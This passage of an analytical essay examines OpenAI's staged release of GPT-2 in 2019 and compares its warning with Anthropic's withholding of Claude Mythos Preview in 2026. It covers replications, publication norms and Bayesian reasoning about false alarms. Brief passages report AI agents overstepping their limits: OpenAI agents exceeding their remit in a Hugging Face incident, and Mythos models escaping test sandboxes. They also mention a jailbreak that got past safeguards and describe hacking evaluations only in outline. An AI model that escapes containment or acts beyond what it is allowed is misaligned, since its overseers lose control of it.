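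This demonstration was slightly weaker than it sounds. Gokaslan and Cohen adapted the code that the Grover team had published and barely changed its training settings. Leahy had at least as much hardware as OpenAI but had to guess many of the settings, and his model was poor. Copying GPT-2 from OpenAI's paper alone was still hard for a newcomer, but became much easier once another group had published working code.

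Meanwhile, companies were training larger models. Nvidia's *MegatronLM* describes a model trained on 512 graphics processors, with 8.3 billion parameters, 5.6 times as many as GPT-2. The model scored 66.5 percent on the LAMBADA benchmark, about three points more than GPT-2. Nvidia published its code, and Shoeybi and colleagues (2019) released the weights of a smaller model in *Megatron-LM*.

Salesforce, a business software company, went further in September. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, released a model with 1.63 billion parameters, which they called the largest language model yet made public. It was also easier to direct than GPT-2. A user could ask for a product review with a given star rating, or type an invented web address and get an article to match. When the researchers made up a CNN address from September 2007 about a meeting between the American president and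 the British prime minister, CTRL wrote a news report in which George W. Bush met Tony Blair. (Blair had left office that June.)

| When (2019) | Model | Largest version (parameters) | What outsiders could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Grover | 1.5 billion | Code; largest weights at first only by emailing the researchers |
| June | Leahy's copy | 1.5 billion | Code and two smaller models |
| August | Nvidia's model | 8.3 billion | Code, then the weights of a smaller model |
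| Late August | OpenGPT-2 | 1.5 billion | Weights and a reconstruction of the training data |
| September | CTRL | 1.63 billion | All weights |
| 5 November | GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | All weights |

The delay made a difference only to people who could download and fine-tune a model but didn't have $50,000 or free computing from Google to train one. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* argues that a publication is most useful to people in this "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the research but couldn't have produced it themselves. An intelligence agency could have trained its own GPT-2 in the spring of 2019, and someone who couldn't run the code had little use for the weights. The delay kept a full-size model from the people in between for about six months, though they could use the 355-million-parameter version from May.

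By September, a spammer who wanted a large model could download CTRL, so the last two months of the delay gave the public almost no protection.

### What researchers and defenders gained

OpenAI's four partner universities studied its larger models under legal agreements, but they could have done this work more easily with public weights. For their first survey, Kreps and McCain used a version that anyone could download.

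The delay gave OpenAI some results before its last irreversible decision, the release of the full model. If it had published everything in February, the same surveys would have come after the model was already in circulation. This benefit of staged release was modest here, since the findings don't seem to have changed any release date.

The benefit to people building detectors is more doubtful. The samples that OpenAI published in May only partly made up for the withheld weights, which would have let them generate as many samples as they liked, including from fine-tuned copies. When OpenAI released the full model's weights in November, it said it was doing so "to facilitate detection", which comes close to conceding the critics' point that withholding them had made detection harder.

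OpenAI also hoped that others would use the time to prepare. In its August update, it listed developments since the announcement, including new research papers, meetings about publication, a tool for spotting synthetic text and its own testimony to Congress. The list didn't include any website, newspaper or government agency that had improved its defenses. OpenAI may not have heard of such changes, but in the one real test from that autumn, more than eight months after the announcement, Max Weiss's bot submitted 1,001 fake comments to Medicaid.gov with little trouble.

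Gokaslan thought the delay was too long. In an interview for *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, he pointed out that people who find a flaw in a program often wait only about a month before publishing it. But fake text had no comparable quick fix. That could be a reason for a longer delay, because defenders needed more time, or for no delay, because they had no fix to finish. Defenders made no visible preparations in 2019, which favors the second argument.

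### Imitators and publication norms

Several developers imitated OpenAI's caution. Hugging Face, a company that makes tools for language models, built a chatbot on GPT-2 and decided in May not to release the large version. The startup AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, and pointed out that this was the same size as the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. The Grover team at first gave its largest weights only to researchers who asked by email, then published them several months later.

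These decisions are the clearest effect of the delay, since few developers would have held back models of a size that OpenAI had already released. But one group that disagreed was enough to undo them. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, where Grover was partly built, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

OpenAI also worked with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit it belongs to. The two hosted a dinner on publication norms in the spring and began a research project on the subject in June. They wanted to draw up questions that scientists should ask before they publish. The Partnership's research director, Peter Eckersley, called the staged release "a useful experiment" that had uncovered many subtle problems.

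Salesforce soon used this work. Before releasing CTRL, it asked experts at the Partnership to review the plan and held an exercise to imagine how people might misuse the model. It published CTRL with a code of conduct, some questions from the Partnership's early drafts, and an email address where users could report what they were doing. Keskar and colleagues acknowledged that the code had no legal force. They chose not to rely on self-regulation, citing historical evidence that scientists' voluntary bans on their own work don't control technologies with so many uses. The discussion OpenAI had started made Salesforce more careful about how it released CTRL but did not prevent the release.

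Wider changes in publication norms are harder to credit to GPT-2. A retrospective from CSET calls the debate a step in the right direction, but notes that the field had not agreed on firm norms by the end of 2019. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, treats GPT-2 as a prime example of changing norms and also mentions a conference that rejected four papers on ethical grounds after advisers reviewed them. Researchers who already knew about AI safety or thought it important were more likely to want such reviews before publication.

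Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because people had been discussing the misuse of AI research since at least 2018. But it would have happened more slowly, because most researchers had no reason to take a side until OpenAI withheld a model they badly wanted.

### Research and uses held back

*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarizes a case study by Newman on the drawbacks of staged release. After OpenAI released the full model, a doctor from Imperial College London took only 24 hours to adapt it to write scientific abstracts. An earlier release could have allowed this months sooner. Newman also shared the critics' worry about independent evaluation.

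Most of these losses were modest, such as a few months' wait for a program that drafts abstracts. Many people also managed with the smaller versions. By July a company had built a code-completion tool on GPT-2, and a website had been letting the public try the model since May. Researchers who needed the full model lost more, especially those at universities that couldn't afford to train one.

The delay also led people to do work twice. The Brown students used $50,000 worth of computing to make something that OpenAI already had. They tried several times to reach the authors of the GPT-2 paper with questions about the model and how to evaluate it, without success. (Leahy did get help from OpenAI with his evaluation.)

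Their work had one lasting benefit, the dataset OpenWebText. OpenAI had not published its full training data, so Gokaslan and Cohen collected web pages in much the same way and released them. By 2023, few people had much use for a copy of GPT-2 itself. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that people were still downloading OpenWebText almost 500,000 times a month that year.

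OpenAI also lost credibility with many of the researchers whose cooperation it wanted, because they thought it was seeking publicity. This made the norms harder to spread. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist and a co-author of the CTRL paper, at first criticized the delay, arguing that such models weren't dangerous. He later accepted that they were, and argued that this was a reason to publish them, so that researchers could expose and guard against misuse.

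### Whether withholding GPT-2 provoked the copies

Jack Clark came to suspect that the delay had backfired. In *Import AI 375*, a newsletter issue reviewing the episode, he wrote that slowly releasing GPT-2 had "spurred a greater interest" in building and publishing similar models, and he named CTRL, OpenGPT-2 and Grover. He thought there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had simply published the model, because fewer people would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong.

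He is almost certainly right about OpenGPT-2. Its creators said they were testing OpenAI's strategy, and nobody would spend $50,000 to copy a model that is free to download. Leahy had also meant to publish in defiance of OpenAI. Grover is less certain. In Shevlane's account, the University of Washington researchers gave up on OpenAI's terms and built their own model, which suggests that the delay played a part. But they also wanted a model that could write an article to fit a headline, which GPT-2 could not do reliably.

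If the delay did lead to Grover, it helped to undermine itself. The Brown students used code from the Grover team, OpenAI's best-known imitator, to build OpenGPT-2, which ended OpenAI's monopoly on a model of this size.

Clark's explanation works less well for the companies. Nvidia wanted to show how to train very large models on its hardware, and Salesforce wanted a model that users could control. Both would probably have built their models anyway. Salesforce may have published all its weights partly in response to OpenAI, since Socher had criticized the delay. But Keskar and colleagues gave a more general reason, that science depends on openness and on others being able to replicate results.

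Even if Clark is entirely right, the copies can't have given abusers a model like GPT-2 earlier than an immediate release would have, because they only shortened the delay from nine months to six. Any harm from the backlash came from more people learning how to build such models and more of them coming to regard warnings about AI as a challenge.

### The falling cost of a copy

Clark also argued that OpenAI could not have controlled the technology for long, because nobody can control something that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years. He cited an estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and calculated that the same job would cost roughly $250 in 2024.

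A newer estimate is lower still. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who put the original cost at about $43,000, for 32 of Google's chips running for a week at $8 an hour each. In January 2026 Karpathy could train a model that scored higher than GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests in about three hours, for $73. That is a fall of about 600 times in seven years, or 2.5 times a year. If the cost falls at a steady rate from a starting value of $C_0$, then after $t$ years it is

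$$C(t)=\frac{C_0}{2.5^{\,t}}$$

At this rate, the cost of training GPT-2 would have fallen from $43,000 to about $22,000 during the nine-month delay. A company, a government or a student with free computing could easily have trained it at either price. The delay was short because GPT-2 was already cheap to train, and the falling price contributed little.

Clark's argument is therefore stronger against a permanent ban than against a pause. It also depends on how much the model initially costs to train. If costs fell at the same rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would take about eight years to become as cheap as GPT-2 was in 2019. Withholding its weights could keep it from small groups for much longer, though not from a rival with a similar budget or anyone who stole the weights.

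### What became of staged release

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and offered it through a paid API instead of repeating the staged release. This lets a developer admit users gradually rather than publish larger and larger models, and the income removes one of the main pressures to publish. But outside researchers cannot inspect or alter the weights.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that independent auditors examine a model during a staged release, and that a neutral board choose who gets early access. When the developer chooses, auditors may fear losing their access if they publish unflattering findings. The GPT-2 partnerships had this weakness, because OpenAI decided who could study the larger models and on what terms.

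*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* defends withholding against the objection that someone else will publish anyway. It argues that researchers should ignore this objection and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. If every laboratory reasons that the others will publish, all of them will publish, even if they would all prefer to wait. This is a good reason to try to build a norm, but a poor guide to a single release once copies are public, because withholding the model then protects nobody.

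Chip Huyen, the Nvidia engineer who had told MIT Technology Review that staged release was not particularly useful for GPT-2, still thought it might set a precedent for later developers. Some followed part of the approach by giving selected testers access before everyone else, but publishing the weights of one model in increasing sizes, months apart, did not become standard practice.

OpenAI itself dropped staged release when it returned to open weights. In August 2025 it published two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on the same day. To find the worst that an abuser could do, it had first fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and had concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. In 2019 it had instead published smaller models first and watched what people did with them.

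## How much one false alarm says about the next warning

OpenAI's alarm about GPT-2 was too strong, and that counts against its judgment, but it isn't enough reason to dismiss the next warning from OpenAI or another developer. An example with invented numbers helps show how much people should discount that warning.

### A worked example

Suppose that 10 percent of new models are seriously harmful and that there are two kinds of developer. A discerning developer warns about 90 percent of harmful models and 20 percent of harmless ones. An indiscriminate developer warns about 90 percent of both, so its warnings don't help distinguish harmful models from harmless ones. An observer doesn't know which kind a given developer is and initially considers the two equally likely.

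The developer then warns about a model that turns out to be harmless. An indiscriminate developer is four and a half times as likely to make this mistake, so the chance that the developer is discerning falls from 50 percent to 18 percent:

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.2}{0.5\times 0.2+0.5\times 0.9}\approx 0.18$$

That is a heavy loss of reputation, but the developer's next warning loses much less. If $r$ is the chance that the developer is discerning, the chance that its next warning is right is

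$$\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{0.1\times 0.9+0.9\times\left[0.2r+0.9(1-r)\right]}$$

This is about 15 percent when $r$ is 50 percent and about 11 percent when $r$ is 18 percent. The fall is small because a warning was weak evidence even before the false alarm. Harmless models are nine times as common as harmful ones, so even a discerning developer's warnings are right only a third of the time. An indiscriminate developer's warnings are right 10 percent of the time, the same as the share of all models that are harmful. More false alarms would bring the figure closer to 10 percent but never below it.

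Now suppose someone else tests the model and gets a result that is 50 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. This multiplies the odds by 50, which raises the chance of serious harm from 11 percent to about 87 percent. If the developer had never raised a false alarm, the same result would have raised it to about 90 percent. Strong independent evidence therefore makes the developer's record almost irrelevant.

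### Which assumptions matter

Each row of the table below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Assumption changed | Chance developer is discerning, after false alarm | Next warning right, before false alarm | Next warning right, after false alarm | After false alarm, with independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 15% | 11% | 87% |
| 1% of models are harmful, not 10% | 18% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 37% |
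| 30% of models are harmful | 18% | 41% | 33% | 96% |
| Observer starts 90% sure the developer is discerning | 67% | 27% | 19% | 92% |
| Evidence is 5 times as likely if the danger is real, not 50 | 18% | 15% | 11% | 39% |

The false alarm matters most when people already trusted the developer, and even then it only lowers the chance that the next warning is right from 27 to 19 percent. The share of models that are harmful and the strength of the outside evidence affect that chance much more. When a new warning comes out, two people who argue about GPT-2 may actually disagree about how common dangerous models are.

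Evidence as strong as 50 to 1 is hard to get, because a test usually measures what a model can do, not what people will do with it. Suppose that 90 percent of seriously harmful models would pass a test of some dangerous ability, but so would 30 percent of models that end up doing little harm. A seriously harmful model is then only three times as likely to pass as one that does little harm, so a pass raises the chance of serious harm from 11 percent to 28 percent. The 2019 surveys of GPT-2's credibility provided this weaker kind of evidence.

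A fair record also has to include the models that a developer released without a warning. In the example, a discerning developer gives no warning for 80 percent of harmless models, and an indiscriminate one gives none for 10 percent. If a developer that has raised one false alarm then releases a harmless model without a warning, the chance that it is discerning rises from 18 percent to 64 percent. Its next warning has an 18 percent chance of being right, which is better than before the false alarm. These releases are easy to overlook because people remember GPT-2 from the headlines, and a developer gets none for correctly judging a model harmless.

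### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a language model, Claude Mythos Preview, but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to eleven large organizations, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

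Before Mythos, no major developer had judged a system too dangerous for the public since GPT-2, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Commentators immediately brought up the precedent. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that Anthropic's approach came "right out of OpenAI's early playbook" and had "elements of a publicity stunt". It pointed out that the world had welcomed GPT-3 and adjusted to the faults of later models, though it conceded that Anthropic's caution might be justified. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, bet that the model was probably not as bad as the reports suggested.

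Others cited the GPT-2 case to defend Anthropic. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, called OpenAI's decision "caution born out of ignorance" but argued that Anthropic knew exactly what its model could do. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted in The Decoder, agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but thought the caution was warranted this time.

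The skeptics compare the people giving the warnings, some of whom had also signed the GPT-2 announcement. Their comparison is a reason to lower $r$, but the example suggests that lowering $r$ alone has little effect. Romero compares the evidence, which matters more. But he goes too far, because Anthropic knew what the model could do in tests but not what attackers would do with it.

### How the two warnings compare

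GPT-2 and Mythos Preview posed different kinds of harm. GPT-2 could do harm only if people read its text and believed it, or at least wasted time on it. Mythos Preview threatened the software that banks, hospitals and power grids rely on. An attack on a computer doesn't have to persuade anybody, and it can do damage much faster than a fake news story.

Anthropic also had far better evidence. It reported that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The Decoder reports that the model successfully exploited flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times in Anthropic's tests, while Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, had done so twice in several hundred attempts. In February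 2019, OpenAI reported how well GPT-2 predicted text and showed some samples, but it didn't compare GPT-2 with an older program, or with a person, at writing spam or propaganda.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report of more than 240 pages on the model's abilities and behavior, came out on the same day as the warning. Outsiders still had to take much on trust in April, because about 99 percent of the flaws were unfixed and Anthropic could not safely describe them. For many, it instead published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Anyone can later check whether a document matches its hash, so people would notice if Anthropic rewrote its findings. But a hash doesn't show that the flaw described in the document is real or serious.

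The UK government's AI Security Institute had early access to the model and could run its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73 percent of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, none of which any model could do before April 2025. The institute had also built a simulated company network. Taking it over required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

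Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the result was like scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper.

Some software maintainers had noticed a change before Anthropic's announcement. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the main developers of the Linux kernel, said that AI-written reports of flaws had been mostly worthless until about a month earlier, when "the world switched". His observation is independent evidence that the ability was real, because he had no stake in Anthropic's warning and was describing AI tools in general.

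The commercial interests are harder to compare. In 2019 OpenAI was accused of seeking publicity, but it planned to give GPT-2 away, so withholding it cost the company no sales. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) argued that withholding Mythos Preview was costing Anthropic billions in revenue. Martin observed that organizations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity". Both can be right, because a company can issue a warning without giving up the revenue it would lose by withholding a product. Losing sales, like losing standing, makes it less tempting to warn just for show, but Anthropic gave up less than it appeared to. It planned to charge its partners once their free credits ran out, and the DeepLearning.AI article argued that a company has little to lose by waiting while its model is ahead of its competitors'.

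| | GPT-2, February 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Fake news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing | Attacks on important software |
| Developer's evidence | Text samples and tests of prediction | Thousands of reported flaws, a few of them published and fixed |
| Comparison with an older model at the harmful task | None | 181 successes against 2 in the Firefox test |
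| Outside tests | None published with the warning | UK AI Security Institute |
| Cost of withholding | No lost sales | Lost or delayed sales |
| Condition for wider release | None, only a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months | Safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs |
| Probability or date of the harm | None | None |

The last row is a weakness that Anthropic repeated. "Could be severe" is no easier to score than OpenAI's "can also imagine".

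### What followed

The institute soon had reason to raise its estimate of the model's capabilities. In May it tested a newer version, which took over the simulated company network in six of ten attempts. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version also completed a second simulation, which the first version had failed, in three of ten attempts.

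Anthropic ended the strictest limits after about two months. In early June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to everyone. When a request to Fable 5 looked dangerous, a weaker model took over. The less restricted Mythos 5 went only to organizations Anthropic had approved. About a week later the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic shut down access to both models. Masnick and Gellis report on Techdirt that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The shutdown was temporary, and by October security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the next version, which was better at finding flaws and less likely to break out of a closed test environment.

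OpenAI released Astra, a model with comparable abilities, in a similar way, adding safeguards and monitoring high-risk users more closely instead of withholding it. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and a persistent attacker can make many requests.

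EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that by 2 November outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of the flaws Anthropic reported and confirmed 6,009, or 94 percent. This supports the claim that there were thousands of real flaws. However, the reviewers were checking whether each flaw existed, and a real flaw may still be of little use to an attacker.

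Fixing the flaws went slowly. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, a security company that tracks software flaws, counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, just 15 of them dated after the start of September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) found part of this criticism fair. But the ledger covers only open-source software, so companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own products without appearing in it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported that by the end of November Anthropic had confirmed 629 fixes in open-source projects, out of 5,087 flaws.

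### Whether attacks rose with the number of flaws

By mid-November 2026, people had reported about twice as many software flaws that year as in all of 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites one count of 97,664, up from 48,150. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI, but credits Anthropic with only 442, about 0.5 percent of the year's total. Attackers had exploited two of those 442.

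Attacks rose more slowly, at least at first. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report for VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) compared the first half of 2026 with the previous six months. The number of newly published flaws rose by 45 percent, while the number that VulnCheck newly identified as exploited rose by 10 percent, to 495. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, much the same as in earlier years. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 percent, close to the rate for all flaws. Garrity concluded that the danger had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available", but added that the risk was not imaginary and that attacks often come months or years after a flaw becomes public.

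Some of Garrity's figures are less reassuring. The median time between the publication of a flaw and the first evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. The Google Threat Intelligence Group was also more worried. Its *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Greig (2026) reported in *Google* that the group had counted 141 exploited flaws by the end of August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace the total for 2026 would be about 212, an increase of two thirds.

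Google counts far fewer exploited flaws than VulnCheck does, so their totals aren't comparable, but both show an increase. VulnCheck found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent. At that rate, the number of exploited flaws would still rise from 700 to 1,400 if the total number of flaws rose from 50,000 to 100,000. Neither company's count measures damage, since attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands.

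Attacks increased in 2026, but there is no sign yet of the severe consequences that Anthropic warned of. This is weaker evidence of a false alarm than there was for GPT-2. Anyone could download the full GPT-2 from November 2019 and use it without safeguards, yet little misuse followed. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview that way. Garrity studied the first half of 2026, which included less than three months after the announcement, and only selected organizations could use the model for most of that time. If the partners fixed the most dangerous flaws first, there would be no severe consequences to see even if the warning was correct.

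### Whether a record on fake text applies to other dangers

To forecast misuse, a developer has to judge what the model can do, whether people will use it to do harm, and whether the victims' defenses will fail. OpenAI was roughly right about GPT-2's ability to write credible text but wrong about how soon people would use that ability. It also seems to have given little thought to what propagandists and spammers lacked.

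This record is weak evidence about how well developers can measure a model's hacking ability. A program either breaks into a test network or doesn't, so developers and outsiders can check the result much more easily than they can check whether a news story would mislead voters. The record is more relevant to predictions about attackers. Criminals who already have more known flaws than they can use may gain little from another thousand, just as propagandists with plenty of articles gained little from GPT-2. Garrity's figures fit this explanation. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that every defender should take Mythos seriously but that the harm would probably be "far lower than the worst-case scenarios".

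Suppose, in the example, there is a 30 percent chance that good judgment about fake text and good judgment about hacking go together, and a 70 percent chance that they are unrelated. One false alarm about text then lowers the chance that the developer is discerning about hacking from 50 percent to about 40 percent, and the chance that its next warning about hacking is right from 15 percent to 14 percent. If the next warning comes from another company, the effect should be smaller still, unless the same people made both judgments.

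The lesson applies even less to a danger such as an engineered disease. Spam does little harm without thousands of willing abusers, so misjudging the average abuser's motives makes the forecast wrong. But a single person might be enough to cause a pandemic, so a developer could be wrong about how nearly everyone will behave and still be right to worry about a model that could help create the disease.

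### Dangers that people underestimated

GPT-2's potential for misuse was overestimated, but forecasters have also underestimated AI's abilities. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months. Abilities would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend.

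The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a new simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took over the network in every completed run, whereas an earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, so members of the public could not simply have done the same. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress had surprised the institute.

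The institute is a government tester with no product to sell, so its errors are not evidence about how developers behave. But developers are sometimes surprised too. Anthropic's Mythos Preview gained its hacking skills from training in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically for security work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that large training runs are experiments and that their results sometimes surprise the company. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he also described an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents clearly went beyond what they were supposed to do.

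Such underestimates belong in a developer's record, but they shouldn't cancel out its false alarms. A company that exaggerated the danger of fake text and missed the danger of hacking could have an average error of zero even though it judged both dangers poorly. The two kinds of error also have different effects. Suppose again that 10 percent of models are harmful. One developer warns about 90 percent of harmful models and 20 percent of harmless ones, while a second warns about 45 percent of harmful models and 10 percent of harmless ones.

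| | First developer | Reluctant developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm after a warning | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of harm after no warning | 1.4% | 6.4% |

The two developers' warnings are equally credible, but a model released without a warning is more than four times as likely to be harmful if it comes from the reluctant developer. False alarms are a reason to take a developer's warnings less seriously, and missed dangers are a reason to be less reassured when it gives no warning. Critics who mention only GPT-2 are addressing how seriously to take a warning. Most models are released without one, and people have to decide how much that tells them about whether the model is safe.

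### What makes a warning checkable

People could keep such a record only if they could tell afterward which warnings were right. A developer can help by giving dates and probabilities, which OpenAI's 2019 warning lacked, and by defining the danger before it tests the model, so that it can't adjust the definition to suit the result. OpenAI defined the danger in advance for hacking. A model counts as "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help. Before releasing Astra, the company announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. This is a weak claim, since a company that had run no tests could say the same about any model. But because OpenAI had already defined the level, outsiders can compare later results, such as those of the institute's December test, with the definition.

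The definition is most useful if the developer applies it to every model and publishes the results for those that don't meet it. OpenAI had rated Astra's predecessors below Critical, so its record includes models it did not warn about as well as those it did. With such a record, a critic could count both false alarms and missed dangers instead of arguing about the one case everyone remembers.

The evidence should include a comparison with what people can already do, because the dispute is about how much harm a new model would add. Anthropic did this when it compared Mythos Preview with its previous best model, and so did the institute. A comparison with a skilled attacker using the older model would have been better.

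Someone other than the developer should be able to repeat at least part of the test. In the worked example, the outside result was much stronger evidence than the warning, but only because it didn't depend on the developer's word. A tester whom the company chooses and can drop is less independent. Pachocki wants widely required safety standards that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Auditors could also examine details that are too dangerous to publish, which nobody can do from a hash alone.

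A developer that takes precautions should predict what will happen both with and without them. For example, Anthropic could have forecast a 40 percent chance that the number of exploited flaws would double within a year if it released Mythos Preview without safeguards, and a 15 percent chance if it carried out its plan. (These numbers are invented too.) Only the second forecast could be tested, but a year without a doubling would no longer look like proof that the warning was false. Over several models, people could check whether events that the company gave a 15 percent chance happened about 15 percent of the time.

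Anthropic also has to report back, because it promised to publish within 90 days what it had learned and set deadlines for disclosing individual flaws. Those deadlines let Garrity point out in the summer that more than 150 findings were past due without an update.

The most recent warning meets almost none of these conditions. On 24 November 2026, Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) summarized an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. According to Axios, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most powerful models can be safely released. These employees know the models better than any outsider and have less reason than a press office to seek publicity. But outsiders can't test the unreleased models, and a general fear that a model is unsafe gives them no specific result to look for.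 An independent test of those models would be much more informative than another argument about GPT-2.
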